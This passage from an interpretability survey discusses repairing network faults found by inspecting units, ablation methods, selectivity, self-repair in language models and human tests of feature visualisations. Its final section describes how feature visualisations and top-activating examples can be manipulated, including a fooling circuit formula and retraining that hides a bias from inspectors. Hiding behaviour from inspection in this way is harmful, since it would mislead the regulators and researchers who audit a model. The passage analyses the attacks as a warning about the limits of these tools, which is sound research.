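Bau and colleagues measured the improvement with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the activations that generated and real images produce in a classifier. A lower FID means the two sets of images are more alike. The researchers also showed people pairs of images and asked which looked more realistic.

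| Generator | FID | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.16 | |
| 20 flagged units set to zero | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units set to zero | 43.17 | 49.9% |

The random units are the right control because removing 20 of them makes no difference. The effect therefore depends on which units are removed, and people chose those by visual inspection. Nothing else in the network changes, so there is little doubt about the cause.

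The practical benefit is smaller than the measured improvement because Bau and colleagues computed the FID on 10,000 images chosen for strongly activating the flagged units. These were the images with the worst faults, and the generator's average image presumably improved much less.

A computer can do part of the flagging. For each unit, Bau and colleagues collected the 10,000 images out of 200,000 that activated it most and computed the FID of that set. Of the 20 units with the worst FIDs, 10 were among those that people had flagged. Setting these 20 units to zero also repaired images.

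This repairs the trained generator without changing its architecture. The experiment doesn't explain why training produced such units, and a generator retrained from scratch would probably need its own inspection.

Removing units, called pruning, can also make a network smaller. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, note that earlier studies removed many units and then retrained the network to recover its accuracy. A program can choose which units to prune without anyone visualising them, by ranking them on a measure such as how often each one is active and removing the lowest. Bau and colleagues instead use their unit-by-unit analysis to explain how altered images fool a classifier and to let people edit generated scenes.

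### Grids in dilated networks

Some faults affect a whole layer, such as the grid patterns in dilated residual networks. Researchers can see these faults in feature maps without working out what any one channel detects.

Yu, Koltun and Funkhouser (2017), in *Dilated Residual Networks*, wanted a classifier that keeps more spatial detail than ResNet, which reduces a 224×224 image to a 7×7 grid. They removed the stride from two late stages of the network, which left a 28×28 grid. This alone would have shrunk the receptive fields of the later units, so they also dilated the filters, spacing the weights two or four pixels apart instead of one. Without adding any weights, these changes lowered the top-1 error of an 18-layer network on ImageNet from 30.43% to 28.00%.

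The idea for dilation came from an argument about lost detail, not from inspecting the network. But the resulting feature maps contained grid patterns, which Yu and colleagues set out to remove.

A one-dimensional case shows where the grids come from. A filter with three weights and a dilation of 2 reads positions $x-2$, $x$ and $x+2$, so its outputs at even positions depend only on even inputs, and its outputs at odd positions only on odd inputs. If a single even input is active, the output is a row of active cells with empty ones between them. In two dimensions this becomes a grid. *Smoothed Dilated Convolutions for Improved Dense Prediction* (2018) explains that neighbouring units in such a layer depend on separate sets of inputs, and that these sets stay separate when more layers with the same dilation are added.

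Yu and colleagues made three changes:

- They replaced the max-pooling step after the first convolution with further convolutions. The feature maps had shown that pooling produced strong, very fine patterns, which made the grids worse.
- They added layers at the end with a dilation of 2 and then 1, to smooth the grids out.
- They removed the residual connections around those added layers. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so it let the grid bypass the smoothing.

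The table shows the top-1 errors for classifying an image and for also drawing a box around the object.

| Network | Weights | Classification | Localisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 layers, dilated | 11.7 million | 28.00% | 54.6% |
| First two changes, 26 layers | 21.1 million | 25.19% | 53.8% |
| All three changes, 26 layers | 21.1 million | 24.86% | 52.3% |
| 34 layers, dilated, none of the changes | 21.8 million | 24.81% | 55.5% |

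The changes nearly doubled the number of weights. In classification, the 34-layer network, which still had its grids, did just as well, so the extra weights could account for the whole improvement. In localisation, however, the 26-layer network beat the 34-layer one by 3.2 percentage points, despite being slightly smaller. This makes sense, because a grid in the feature map should matter more when the network has to locate an object.

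Removing the residual connections is the only change with a clean comparison of its own, because it left the number of layers and weights the same. It lowered the errors by 0.3 and 1.5 points.

Other researchers reused the remedy in *Learning Optical Flow via Dilated Networks and Occlusion Reasoning* (2018). Their network, which estimates how each part of a scene moves between two video frames, also ends with layers of decreasing dilation. An alternative that adds no layers is to choose dilations with no common factor, so that successive layers mix the separate sets of inputs.

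### Droplets in StyleGAN

Users of StyleGAN, an image generator by Nvidia, had noticed blobs in its pictures that looked like drops of water. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, looked at the activations inside the generator and found a droplet in every feature map from a resolution of 64×64 upwards, even when none was obvious in the final image.

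They traced it to a normalisation step. StyleGAN controls the look of an image by multiplying each channel by a factor, which can amplify some channels tenfold or more. To control this, the network then rescales each channel separately to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which removes any information in the channels' relative strengths.

Karras and colleagues suspected that the droplets preserved this information. A single spike can set the strength of a whole channel after normalisation. For example, a 64×64 map whose 4,096 values are all 1 or −1, in equal numbers, has a standard deviation of 1, so normalisation leaves it unchanged. Replacing one value with 640 raises the standard deviation to about 10, so normalisation shrinks all the other values to about a tenth of their size.

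The evidence for this explanation is good. When the researchers removed the normalisation, the droplets disappeared. In roughly one image in a thousand, the droplet was missing even with normalisation, and those images were severely corrupted, as we would expect if the later layers relied on the droplet.

Simply removing the step would have cost users some control over the images. StyleGAN2 instead adjusts the weights of each convolution. If $w_{ijk}$ is the weight from input channel $i$ to output channel $j$ at position $k$ in the filter, and $s_i$ is the factor for channel $i$, the new weights are

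$$w''_{ijk} = \frac{s_i\, w_{ijk}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,k} (s_i\, w_{ijk})^2 + \epsilon}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the inputs were independent and had a standard deviation of 1, the outputs would too. The formula uses only the weights and factors, never the actual activations, so a spike in a feature map no longer changes the scale of everything around it.

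The change removed the droplets from both the images and the feature maps. The FID barely moved on a dataset of faces, from 4.40 to 4.39, and fell from 3.27 to 3.04 on cars. Inspection had therefore led to the repair of a fault that people could see but that hardly affected the standard measure, so FID alone would have given little reason to make the change.

Other generators with the same kind of normalisation can have the same problem. *Separating Content and Style for Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (2021) reports water-drop effects in a different generator and removes them in another way, by limiting the normalisation's scale and shift parameters to values between 0 and 1.

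### Stray tokens in vision transformers

Researchers inspecting vision transformers at first looked at tokens. These models have one token for each square of the image and a class token that collects information about the whole image. An attention map shows how strongly the class token draws on each square, and in a model called DINO these maps outlined objects well. Programs such as LOST used DINO's features to locate objects without any labels.

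DINOv2, its successor, was better at most tasks but surprisingly bad at this one. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, looked at its maps and saw isolated bright spots, often on plain background. The tokens there had norms about ten times as large as those of the other tokens. A token's norm is the length of the vector formed by its numbers. In the largest model, 2.37% of the tokens had these unusually large norms.

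Darcet and colleagues then tested what high-norm tokens contain by training simple classifiers on them and on ordinary tokens. A classifier could identify an ordinary token's position in the image 41.7% of the time, compared with 22.8% for a high-norm token. Classifiers did better with high-norm tokens when predicting properties of the whole image. On a dataset of aircraft types, a classifier given one high-norm token was right 79.1% of the time, compared with 17.1% for one ordinary token.

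They concluded that the model reuses tokens from uninformative squares to store information about the whole image. If so, giving it dedicated places for this should free those squares. They added extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image and whose output the model discards. Then they trained three kinds of model with and without registers:

| Model | Classification | Segmentation | Object discovery |
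|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 84.7 → 84.7 | 38.9 → 39.1 | 11.7 → 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2 → 78.1 | 26.6 → 26.7 | 38.8 → 37.1 |
| DINOv2 | 84.3 → 84.8 | 46.6 → 47.9 | 35.3 → 55.4 |

Higher is better in every column. The high-norm tokens disappeared from all three models, and a single register was enough to remove the visible artefacts from DINOv2. The models in each row differ only in the registers, so the comparison is well controlled. Object discovery improved greatly in two models but got slightly worse in OpenCLIP, even though its high-norm tokens had also disappeared.

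Darcet and colleagues' diagnosis doesn't hold for every model either. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on more models in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* In the largest DINOv2 model, the bright spots in the attention maps were high-norm tokens, as the diagnosis predicts. In the next smaller DINOv2 model they examined, some bright spots had ordinary norms. High-norm tokens also appeared in small models such as DeiT3-S, so size alone doesn't explain them.

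### From tokens to neurons

None of this work on registers had looked at single units. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) did so in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, and found a way to avoid the redesign. They tracked the largest token norm through the layers of an OpenCLIP model and saw it jump after the MLP of layer 6. They then averaged each neuron's activation in that MLP over 1,000 images, separately for the highest-norm token and a random other token. Fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active at the high-norm tokens.

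To check that these neurons cause the high norms, they took each neuron's highest activation anywhere in the image, placed it at a position they chose, and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The high-norm token then appeared at the chosen position. They could also arrange several of these tokens in the shape of a heart. The same intervention on random neurons had little effect.

The natural next step was to move the activity out of the image altogether. Jiang and colleagues added one extra token, filled with zeros, to a model that had never had registers, and redirected the neurons to it. No training was necessary. For DINOv2, the results were close to those of a model trained with registers:

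| DINOv2 model | Classification | Segmentation | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No registers | 86.3 | 48.2 | 0.387 |
| Trained registers | 86.7 | 49.1 | 0.382 |
| Untrained register | 86.3 | 49.1 | 0.378 |

Moving the neurons' activations to another token improved object discovery by up to 20 percentage points. The network does need those activations, however. Setting the neurons to zero without moving them lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by about 20%.

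These neurons would be hard to understand by the usual method of looking at their top-activating examples. Those examples would be patches of plain background with little in common, because the neurons don't detect an object or texture. Jiang and colleagues found them by studying their effect on the network, and they point out that most researchers who study single neurons look only for features of the input or output.

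*YARD* (2026) builds on this by adding untrained registers to models that answer questions about images. It uses them to create a vague view of the image, since a register retains the general scene but few local details. Comparing answers based on the vague and full views helps the model avoid describing things that aren't there. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to examine what information the tokens themselves hold.

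### How often do designs begin with inspection?

Zeiler and Fergus say they began by looking at individual filters, as do Shang and colleagues. Most of the other redesigns began with a poor result or a visible fault in the output. Darcet and colleagues started from DINOv2's unexpected failure at object discovery, and Karras and colleagues from blobs that users had complained about. Looking inside the network helped them find the cause, but they already knew that something was wrong.

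Many of the most influential designs did not come from looking at units. ResNet introduced residual connections because adding layers to an ordinary network had increased even its training error. The transformer was designed to process all the words of a text in parallel, which a recurrent network can't do. Both designs addressed training problems that could be described without knowing what any unit detects.

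The balance is similar within a single project. Between StyleGAN and StyleGAN2, the FID on faces fell from 4.40 to 2.84, and the new normalisation accounted for 0.01 of that. The largest drop, from 4.34 to 3.31, came with new generator and discriminator architectures that no longer grew from low to high resolution during training. Karras and colleagues made that change after watching videos in which a face turned while its teeth stayed in place.

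We can't tell from published cases how often inspection leads to a better design, because researchers rarely write up the times they looked at units and learned nothing useful. In the successful cases, the faults were aliasing, grids, droplets and high-norm tokens. These are all regular patterns with no counterpart in the image, so researchers could recognise them as faults and redesign the networks without needing to identify units as detectors of things like dogs or faces.

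## Does a network depend on the units that look meaningful?

A clear picture of a unit shows what activates it, but not what the rest of the network does with the activation. Activation maximisation and top-activating examples use only the layers up to the unit, so the pictures would stay the same if we randomised the weights in every later layer. A unit could respond only to dogs, yet have output weights so close to zero that the network would classify dogs just as well without it.

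Researchers test whether a network depends on a unit by ablating the unit and running test images through the network without retraining it. If nothing changes, the network didn't need the unit for those images, at least while all its other units were working.

### Zero or the average?

Ablation fixes a unit's activation, usually at zero or at its average over a dataset. Suppose one unit is mostly off, with an activation of 10 on one image in ten and 0 on the rest. Another is always on, with an activation of 9 on half the images and 11 on the other half. The table shows how much each kind of ablation changes each unit's activation, averaged over all images.

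| Unit | Set to zero | Set to its average |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly off (average 1) | 1 | 1.8 |
| Always on (average 10) | 10 | 1 |

Setting the mostly-off unit to zero changes nothing on 90% of images, whereas setting it to its average adds a weak false signal on all of those images. Setting the always-on unit to zero gives the later layers a value they never received in training.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared setting channels to zero with setting them to their averages in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Using the averages did significantly more damage, so they used zero in all their experiments. The averages may have done more damage because many of the channels were mostly off.

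In transformers, setting a component's output to zero tends to do more damage. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that all the components write to the same residual stream, so removing one component's usual contribution can give later components inputs unlike any from training. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component.

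Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two effects. Ablation deletes the information a component carried, but the replacement value can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's output, $M(x;a)$ is its output with the component held at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference. Holding the component at any constant deletes the same information, so if zero or the average does more damage than another constant, the extra damage must come from spoofing.

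The test used GPT-2 Small, a language model, on sentences that it had to complete with the right one of two names. For the median component, replacing the output with the best constant did only 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, and 33.0% as much as replacing it with its average. These components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, so the figures may differ for single neurons. Still, a large drop in performance after zero ablation is weak evidence that a component carried much information.

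### Selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues asked whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They measured class selectivity with an index borrowed from neuroscience:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

$\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average on all the other classes. A unit that averages 6 on buses and 2 on everything else has an index of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

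Researchers ablated one unit at a time and measured how much the network's loss on test images rose. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss was 0.095, so selectivity barely predicted how much a unit mattered. In the CIFAR-10 networks the correlation was −0.428, so more selective channels tended to matter less. Early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, selective channels were no more important than others.

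The index is low for a unit that carries some information about many classes. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with mutual information, which can be high for such a unit, and got similar results. They concluded that studying highly selective units, or finding their optimal inputs by activation maximisation, "may be misleading".

### Networks that memorise

The same study found that networks depend more on single units when they have memorised their training data. Morcos and colleagues shuffled some or all of the labels in a training set, so that a network could fit the shuffled ones only by memorising each image's label. They then set more and more units to zero in random order and measured accuracy on the training images rather than new ones, because a network can't generalise from random labels.

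Accuracy fell faster in the networks trained on shuffled labels. Morcos and colleagues had expected this, because a network that memorises has more to store and so uses more of its capacity. Removing a random unit is then more likely to remove information the network uses.

The pattern also appeared without artificially shuffled labels. Among 200 networks with the same architecture and ordinary CIFAR-10 labels, the five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. Across another 192 networks with various training settings, robustness to ablation had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. Ablation could therefore help researchers choose between networks without looking at what any unit detects.

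Adding random noise to all the units also did more damage to networks that had memorised, so their fragility is not limited to the loss of single units.

### Damage to particular classes

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) confirmed that removing one unit hardly affects overall accuracy, but they also measured accuracy on each class separately. They used AlexNet and an 18-layer ResNet, each trained on ImageNet or on a version of Places with 365 scene categories.

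One unit in the scene-trained AlexNet responds to beds. Setting it to zero lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points, though no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

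Choosing the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, because each class has only 200 test images and some will show a drop by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore also ablated random directions, which are blends of all the units in a layer. Ablating a random direction did less damage to the worst-affected class than ablating a real unit did, so chance doesn't explain the whole effect.

Removing more selective units did more damage to the worst-affected class, but not more damage overall. The labels from Network Dissection also helped predict which class a unit's removal would hurt most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to make this prediction using only the unit's overlap with each concept. It was right for 38.67% of the units in two networks it had not trained on, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing among 365 classes.

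These results are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues. When every class has equally many test images, overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies. Take a network with 100 classes and remove either a selective unit or an unselective one:

| Unit removed | Drop in class 1 | Drop in each other class | Overall drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 20 points | 0 | 0.2 points |
| Unselective | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |

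Removing the unselective unit lowers overall accuracy 2.5 times as much as removing the selective one, but removing the selective unit does 40 times as much damage to the worst-hit class. Similarly, removing the bed unit lowers accuracy by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms, but by only 0.1 points on average over 365 classes.

Morcos and colleagues were therefore right that selectivity doesn't predict overall importance, but this evidence doesn't fully support their warning about pictures of selective units. A unit can have a small effect on overall accuracy because it matters for only a few classes. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found that some units mattered for most classes, some for specific classes, and some for none.

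How much a class depends on one unit also varies with training. Zhou and colleagues trained a network with dropout, switching off a random half of the channels in the last convolutional layer for each training batch. Removing a single unit from that layer then did much less damage to the class it affected most. Network Dissection also found far fewer interpretable units in that layer.

### Removing the units behind one scene

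A class may depend on several units, so Bau and colleagues (2020) removed units in groups. They used a VGG-16 classifier trained on 365 scene categories, with 512 units in its last convolutional layer. For each class, they ranked the units by how much accuracy on that class fell when each was removed alone. They used the training images for the ranking and separate images to measure the effect of removing groups, which keeps chance effects in the ranking from inflating the result.

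The four most important units for recognising ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing gives 50%, and at choosing among all 365 classes, where guessing gives 0.27%.

| Units set to zero | Ski resort or not | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | |
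| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The network can hardly recognise ski resorts after 20 of its 512 units are removed. If only those 20 are kept, it recognises ski resorts nearly as well as before but fails at almost everything else. Other classes are similar. On average, removing the 20 most important units for a class left 53.0% accuracy on that class, while removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points.

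The 20 units also help the network recognise scenes other than ski resorts. Overall accuracy fell by 0.7 points, but it would have fallen by only 0.27 points (1/365) if the network had gone from recognising every ski resort to recognising none. More than half of the loss must therefore come from other scenes, perhaps ones with snow or mountains.

Bau and colleagues chose these units because they were important, not because they looked meaningful, but the two are related. Units that ranked among the four most important for many classes matched their concepts more closely than units that mattered for one class or none.

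They also tested units chosen for their meaning in a network that generates images of churches. Setting the 20 units that best matched trees to zero removed 53.3% of the tree pixels and left the buildings intact. This is direct evidence that those units help to draw trees, although nearly half of the tree area remained.

### Can a network do without selective units?

Ablation removes a unit from a network that learned its other weights with that unit present. It can't show whether the network had to learn selective units in the first place. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, made selectivity part of the training objective:

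$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

$\mu_{SI}$ is the selectivity index averaged over the units in each layer and then over layers. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks for each value of $\alpha$.

In an 18-layer ResNet trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, penalising selectivity with $\alpha = -1$ lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. Accuracy was about the same as without the penalty when selectivity was 0.12, and was worse only when selectivity fell below about 0.10. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, down to about 25% at $\alpha = 5$.

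In a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, reducing the units' selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not lower accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of 20 lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

A network could avoid the penalty by moving its selectivity from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the most selective combinations, and found that these also became less selective as the penalty grew. So there is good evidence that image classifiers don't need so much class selectivity, at least for convolutional networks on small images.

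But class selectivity isn't the same as selectivity for a feature. Suppose a unit in a CIFAR-10 network detects fur, with an average activation of 4 on cats, dogs, deer and horses and 0 on the other six classes. Its $\mu_{\max}$ is 4 and its $\mu_{-\max}$ is 12/9 = 1.33, so its index is only 0.5, even though it responds only to fur. A curve detector that responds equally to every class has an index of 0.

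A network could therefore lose much of its class selectivity and still have units that detect fur, wheels and curves. The snow and tree units in the ski resort experiment, for example, could have low class selectivity because snow and trees appear in many kinds of scene. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that they had not measured selectivity for features.

### What single ablations miss

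Removing one unit at a time can also hide the importance of units that duplicate each other. Suppose two units each output 1 when there is a bed in the image, and a later unit becomes active when their sum exceeds 0.5. Neither of the two seems to matter when removed alone, because the later unit still becomes active for beds, but it stops doing so when both are removed.

Morcos and colleagues point out that dropout could encourage this duplication, because a network can withstand the loss of random units by storing the same information in several places. Duplication may also explain why Donnelly and Roegiest could remove the sentiment unit from a classifier with so little effect on its performance. Leavitt and Morcos cite a study by Amjad and colleagues in which selective units seemed unimportant when removed one at a time, but beneficial when units were removed cumulatively.

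Removing units in groups can reveal duplicates, but a layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs and far more groups of three or more. Researchers need a way to choose which groups to test.

In language models, later components sometimes appear to make up for a missing one. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer is ablated, another layer compensates, even in models trained without dropout. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads and found self-repair in models of several families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly between texts and sometimes exceeded the lost effect.

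### Neurons in language models

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair isn't a reaction to damage. They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, pairing each true statement with a false one that differed only in the claimed fact. They replaced a neuron's activation with the one it had on the paired statement, instead of setting it to zero.

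One or two MLP neurons in each model had a large effect. Swapping one neuron's activation in Llama 3 lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 52.7%. In the other three models, swapping a pair of neurons lowered it by 54% to 57%. The Llama neuron is also easy to interpret, since its output weights promote words such as "true" and "yes" and suppress "false". But a swap both removes the original signal and inserts the opposite one, so if the effect is roughly linear, neutralising these neurons would lower the preference by only about half as much.

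Interpretable output weights were not enough to identify important neurons. Ahmad and colleagues selected neurons and parts of attention heads because their output weights promoted or suppressed words related to truth. Some had no effect on the answer, and others made the right answer less likely.

The components that lower the right answer's score could account for self-repair. Suppose a neuron adds 10 to that score, and a later component always subtracts 30% of whatever the neuron adds. Ablating the neuron lowers the score by 7 instead of 10, because the later component no longer subtracts 3. This looks like a repair of 3 points, although the later component is following the same rule as before.

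Ahmad and colleagues tested this by varying the main neurons' signal in steps. They describe the contribution of a later component $r$ as

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for the midpoint between true and false, and −1 for the opposite signal. Of 81 later components, 52 had a clearly negative slope $\gamma_r$, making them counterweights, and 16 had a clearly positive one. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the contributions at two values in between fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues also tested attention heads in GPT-2 Small on the task of choosing between two names. Seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. The evidence for counterweights is therefore good, but it comes from two narrow tasks.

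Setting a neuron to zero can be misleading on the same scale. If the neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, the midpoint is 2. Zero then corresponds to $\lambda = -2$, which is a stronger "false" signal than the false statement produces.

Other recent experiments found that task-specific neurons matter more than randomly chosen ones. In *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026), researchers switched off 28 neurons, about 0.006% of a language model's total. Performance fell by 17.8% when these were the neurons whose impact differed most between examples of the target task and random text. Switching off random neurons, or those with the highest average impact, had almost no effect. Similarly, *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that zeroing an audio model's neurons for certain musical genres harmed genre classification,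 while zeroing random neurons did not.

A unit can also be essential without having any known meaning. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) ranked neurons by how much adding noise to the input changed their activations, then set the top ones to zero. In a 70-billion-parameter model, the probability of "Paris" as the capital of France was 0.74 with one neuron zeroed, 0.46 with two and 0.000005 with three. Testing each neuron alone could easily miss an effect like this.

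Qin and colleagues count over 1.1 billion neurons in a model of similar size, far more than the number of MLP neurons it has, so their results may not apply to MLP neurons in general. Some of the collapse may also come from spoofing, since they set neurons to zero. But vision transformers also need the neurons that produce high-norm tokens, even though these neurons don't detect any object or texture.

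## Do pictures of a unit tell people how it will respond?

If a unit's pictures give people the right idea of what activates it, those people should be able to predict its response to images they haven't seen. Ablation doesn't test this, because it measures what the network loses without the unit. For the first decade of activation maximisation, researchers mostly judged the pictures by eye.

### The forced-choice test

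In the standard test, a person sees reference images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly. The person then looks at two new photographs and picks the one they think activates the unit more. Random guessing is correct 50% of the time.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran this test on channels of GoogLeNet in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Ten people who knew about convolutional networks judged 45 channels in each of three conditions. In two conditions, they saw nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating reference images, which were ImageNet photographs in one and synthetic images made with the method from *Feature Visualization* in the other. In the third, they saw no reference images.

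Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% of the time with photographs. Without reference images, they performed close to chance. They were also more confident with photographs than with synthetic images, and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

Synthetic images therefore help, but less than the photographs included as a simple baseline. The difference is larger than it looks, because half of all guesses are right. If people either know the answer or guess, 82% correct with synthetic images means they knew it on 64% of trials, and 92% with photographs means they knew it on 84%.

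A second experiment, with 80 channels and 23 people, gave a similar result. When people saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, their accuracy was 91% with photographs and 72% with synthetic images. When they saw only one strongly activating image, it was 73% and about 65%. The 13 people without experience of these networks did as well as the ten experts. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, later showed that people can score above 50% in such tests by working out what a unit does not respond to. This can't fully explain the advantage of photographs, because people also did better with them when they saw no weakly activating images.

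Borowski and colleagues made the test easy on purpose, to measure the best performance people could reach. With nine reference images, one of the two new photographs ranked between 91st and 110th out of 50,000 for how strongly it activated the unit, and the other was among the 20 lowest. An accuracy of 92% on such pairs doesn't mean that people could rank two ordinary photographs.

The new images were also photographs, which might seem to favour photographs as references. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to know how units respond to natural images. This is reasonable, but a person could also choose correctly by matching a shared background, such as the grass around lawn mowers, without knowing what activates the unit.

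### Predicting the effect of a change

Supporters of synthetic images argue that these images separate what causes a unit to respond from what merely appears alongside the cause. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* by asking people to predict how covering part of a photograph would affect a unit's response.

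In one experiment, people saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel, each with a plain 90×90-pixel square covering part of it. One copy had the square where it lowered the activation most, and the other had it where the activation stayed highest. People had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. Someone who knows that a channel responds to dogs' eyes should choose the copy where the eyes are visible, even if both copies show a dog on grass.

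Each of 250 people recruited online saw one kind of reference image:

| Nine reference images | Correct |
|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% |
| Photographs, mixed sets, or photographs blurred except for one patch | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

Every kind of reference image helped a little, and none was significantly better than another. People who saw no references still beat chance, probably because some parts of a photograph are more likely than others to matter to any channel. Always choosing the copy that hides less of the main object was correct 63% of the time, as was always choosing the copy whose square covers the more uniform area.

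Carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores. Zimmermann and colleagues excluded inattentive participants, and two of the researchers who took the test did only 1 to 6 percentage points better. Accuracy varied considerably between channels and tended to be higher when the two squares had very different effects. The fixed size of the squares also limits how well anyone could do, because a square can cover only part of what a channel responds to, or cover other things as well.

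These two experiments are a good reason to look at top-activating examples first. People predicted responses to new photographs better from these examples than from synthetic images, and predicted the effect of a change equally well from either. The examples also need no prior. Synthetic images can still suggest an explanation that nobody would have found from the photographs, such as fur instead of dogs' heads. However, the experiments give little support to the claim that synthetic images show causes more clearly. Both experiments used one network and one way of making the images, so images made by a better method might be more helpful.

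### Altering a network to change its pictures

Someone who controls a network can make its synthetic images show almost anything. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) does this by adding a small group of units called a fooling circuit. This works because images made by activation maximisation look unlike photographs at every step, so a simple classifier can detect when someone is running the method.

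Suppose the original network has a unit $F$ that responds to feathers and a unit $D$ that responds to donuts. Let $E$ be the classifier's output, which is 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image, and let $k$ be a large constant. The deceptive unit $A$ is then

$$A = \mathrm{relu}(D - kE) + \mathrm{relu}\big(F - k(1-E)\big)$$

With $k = 100$ and some made-up activations, it behaves as follows:

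| Input | $E$ | $D$ | $F$ | $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a feather | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Photograph of a donut | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Image during activation maximisation | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

For photographs, $A$ equals $F$. During activation maximisation it equals $D$, so the gradient leads to a picture of a donut. Geirhos and colleagues added such a circuit for every output unit of GoogLeNet, so that each unit's picture showed a different class. The classifier occasionally made a mistake, but this lowered the network's top-1 accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make units show the Mona Lisa by replacing $D$ with a filter containing a fixed pattern.

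Another of their methods, which needs no classifier, adds filters with such negative biases that they output zero for every photograph. Synthetic images usually activate a unit far more than any photograph does, and above the level photographs reach, the new filters dominate the result. With these filters added, all 512 units in one layer of a 50-layer ResNet had nearly identical pictures, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

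This matters if, for example, a regulator uses visualisations to inspect a company's network. It matters less to researchers who trained the network themselves, and an inspector could find the added parts by examining the architecture. However, *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) describes a way to change the pictures by further training, without conspicuous additions, while trying to preserve the network's internal representations.

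Top-activating photographs can also be manipulated. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) trained AlexNet further to keep its original outputs while reducing its channels' activations on their top ten images. In the last convolutional layer, other images replaced all the original top examples, and accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point.

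Unlike with the fooling circuit, the new examples do activate the altered channels most. The attack changes what the channels do but barely changes the network's answers. Nanfack and colleagues also used a version of it to hide a bias, by making a channel's top images look fairer while the network's decisions remained unfair. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) presents an attack that changes synthetic images and photographs together, so comparing the two is not a reliable defence.

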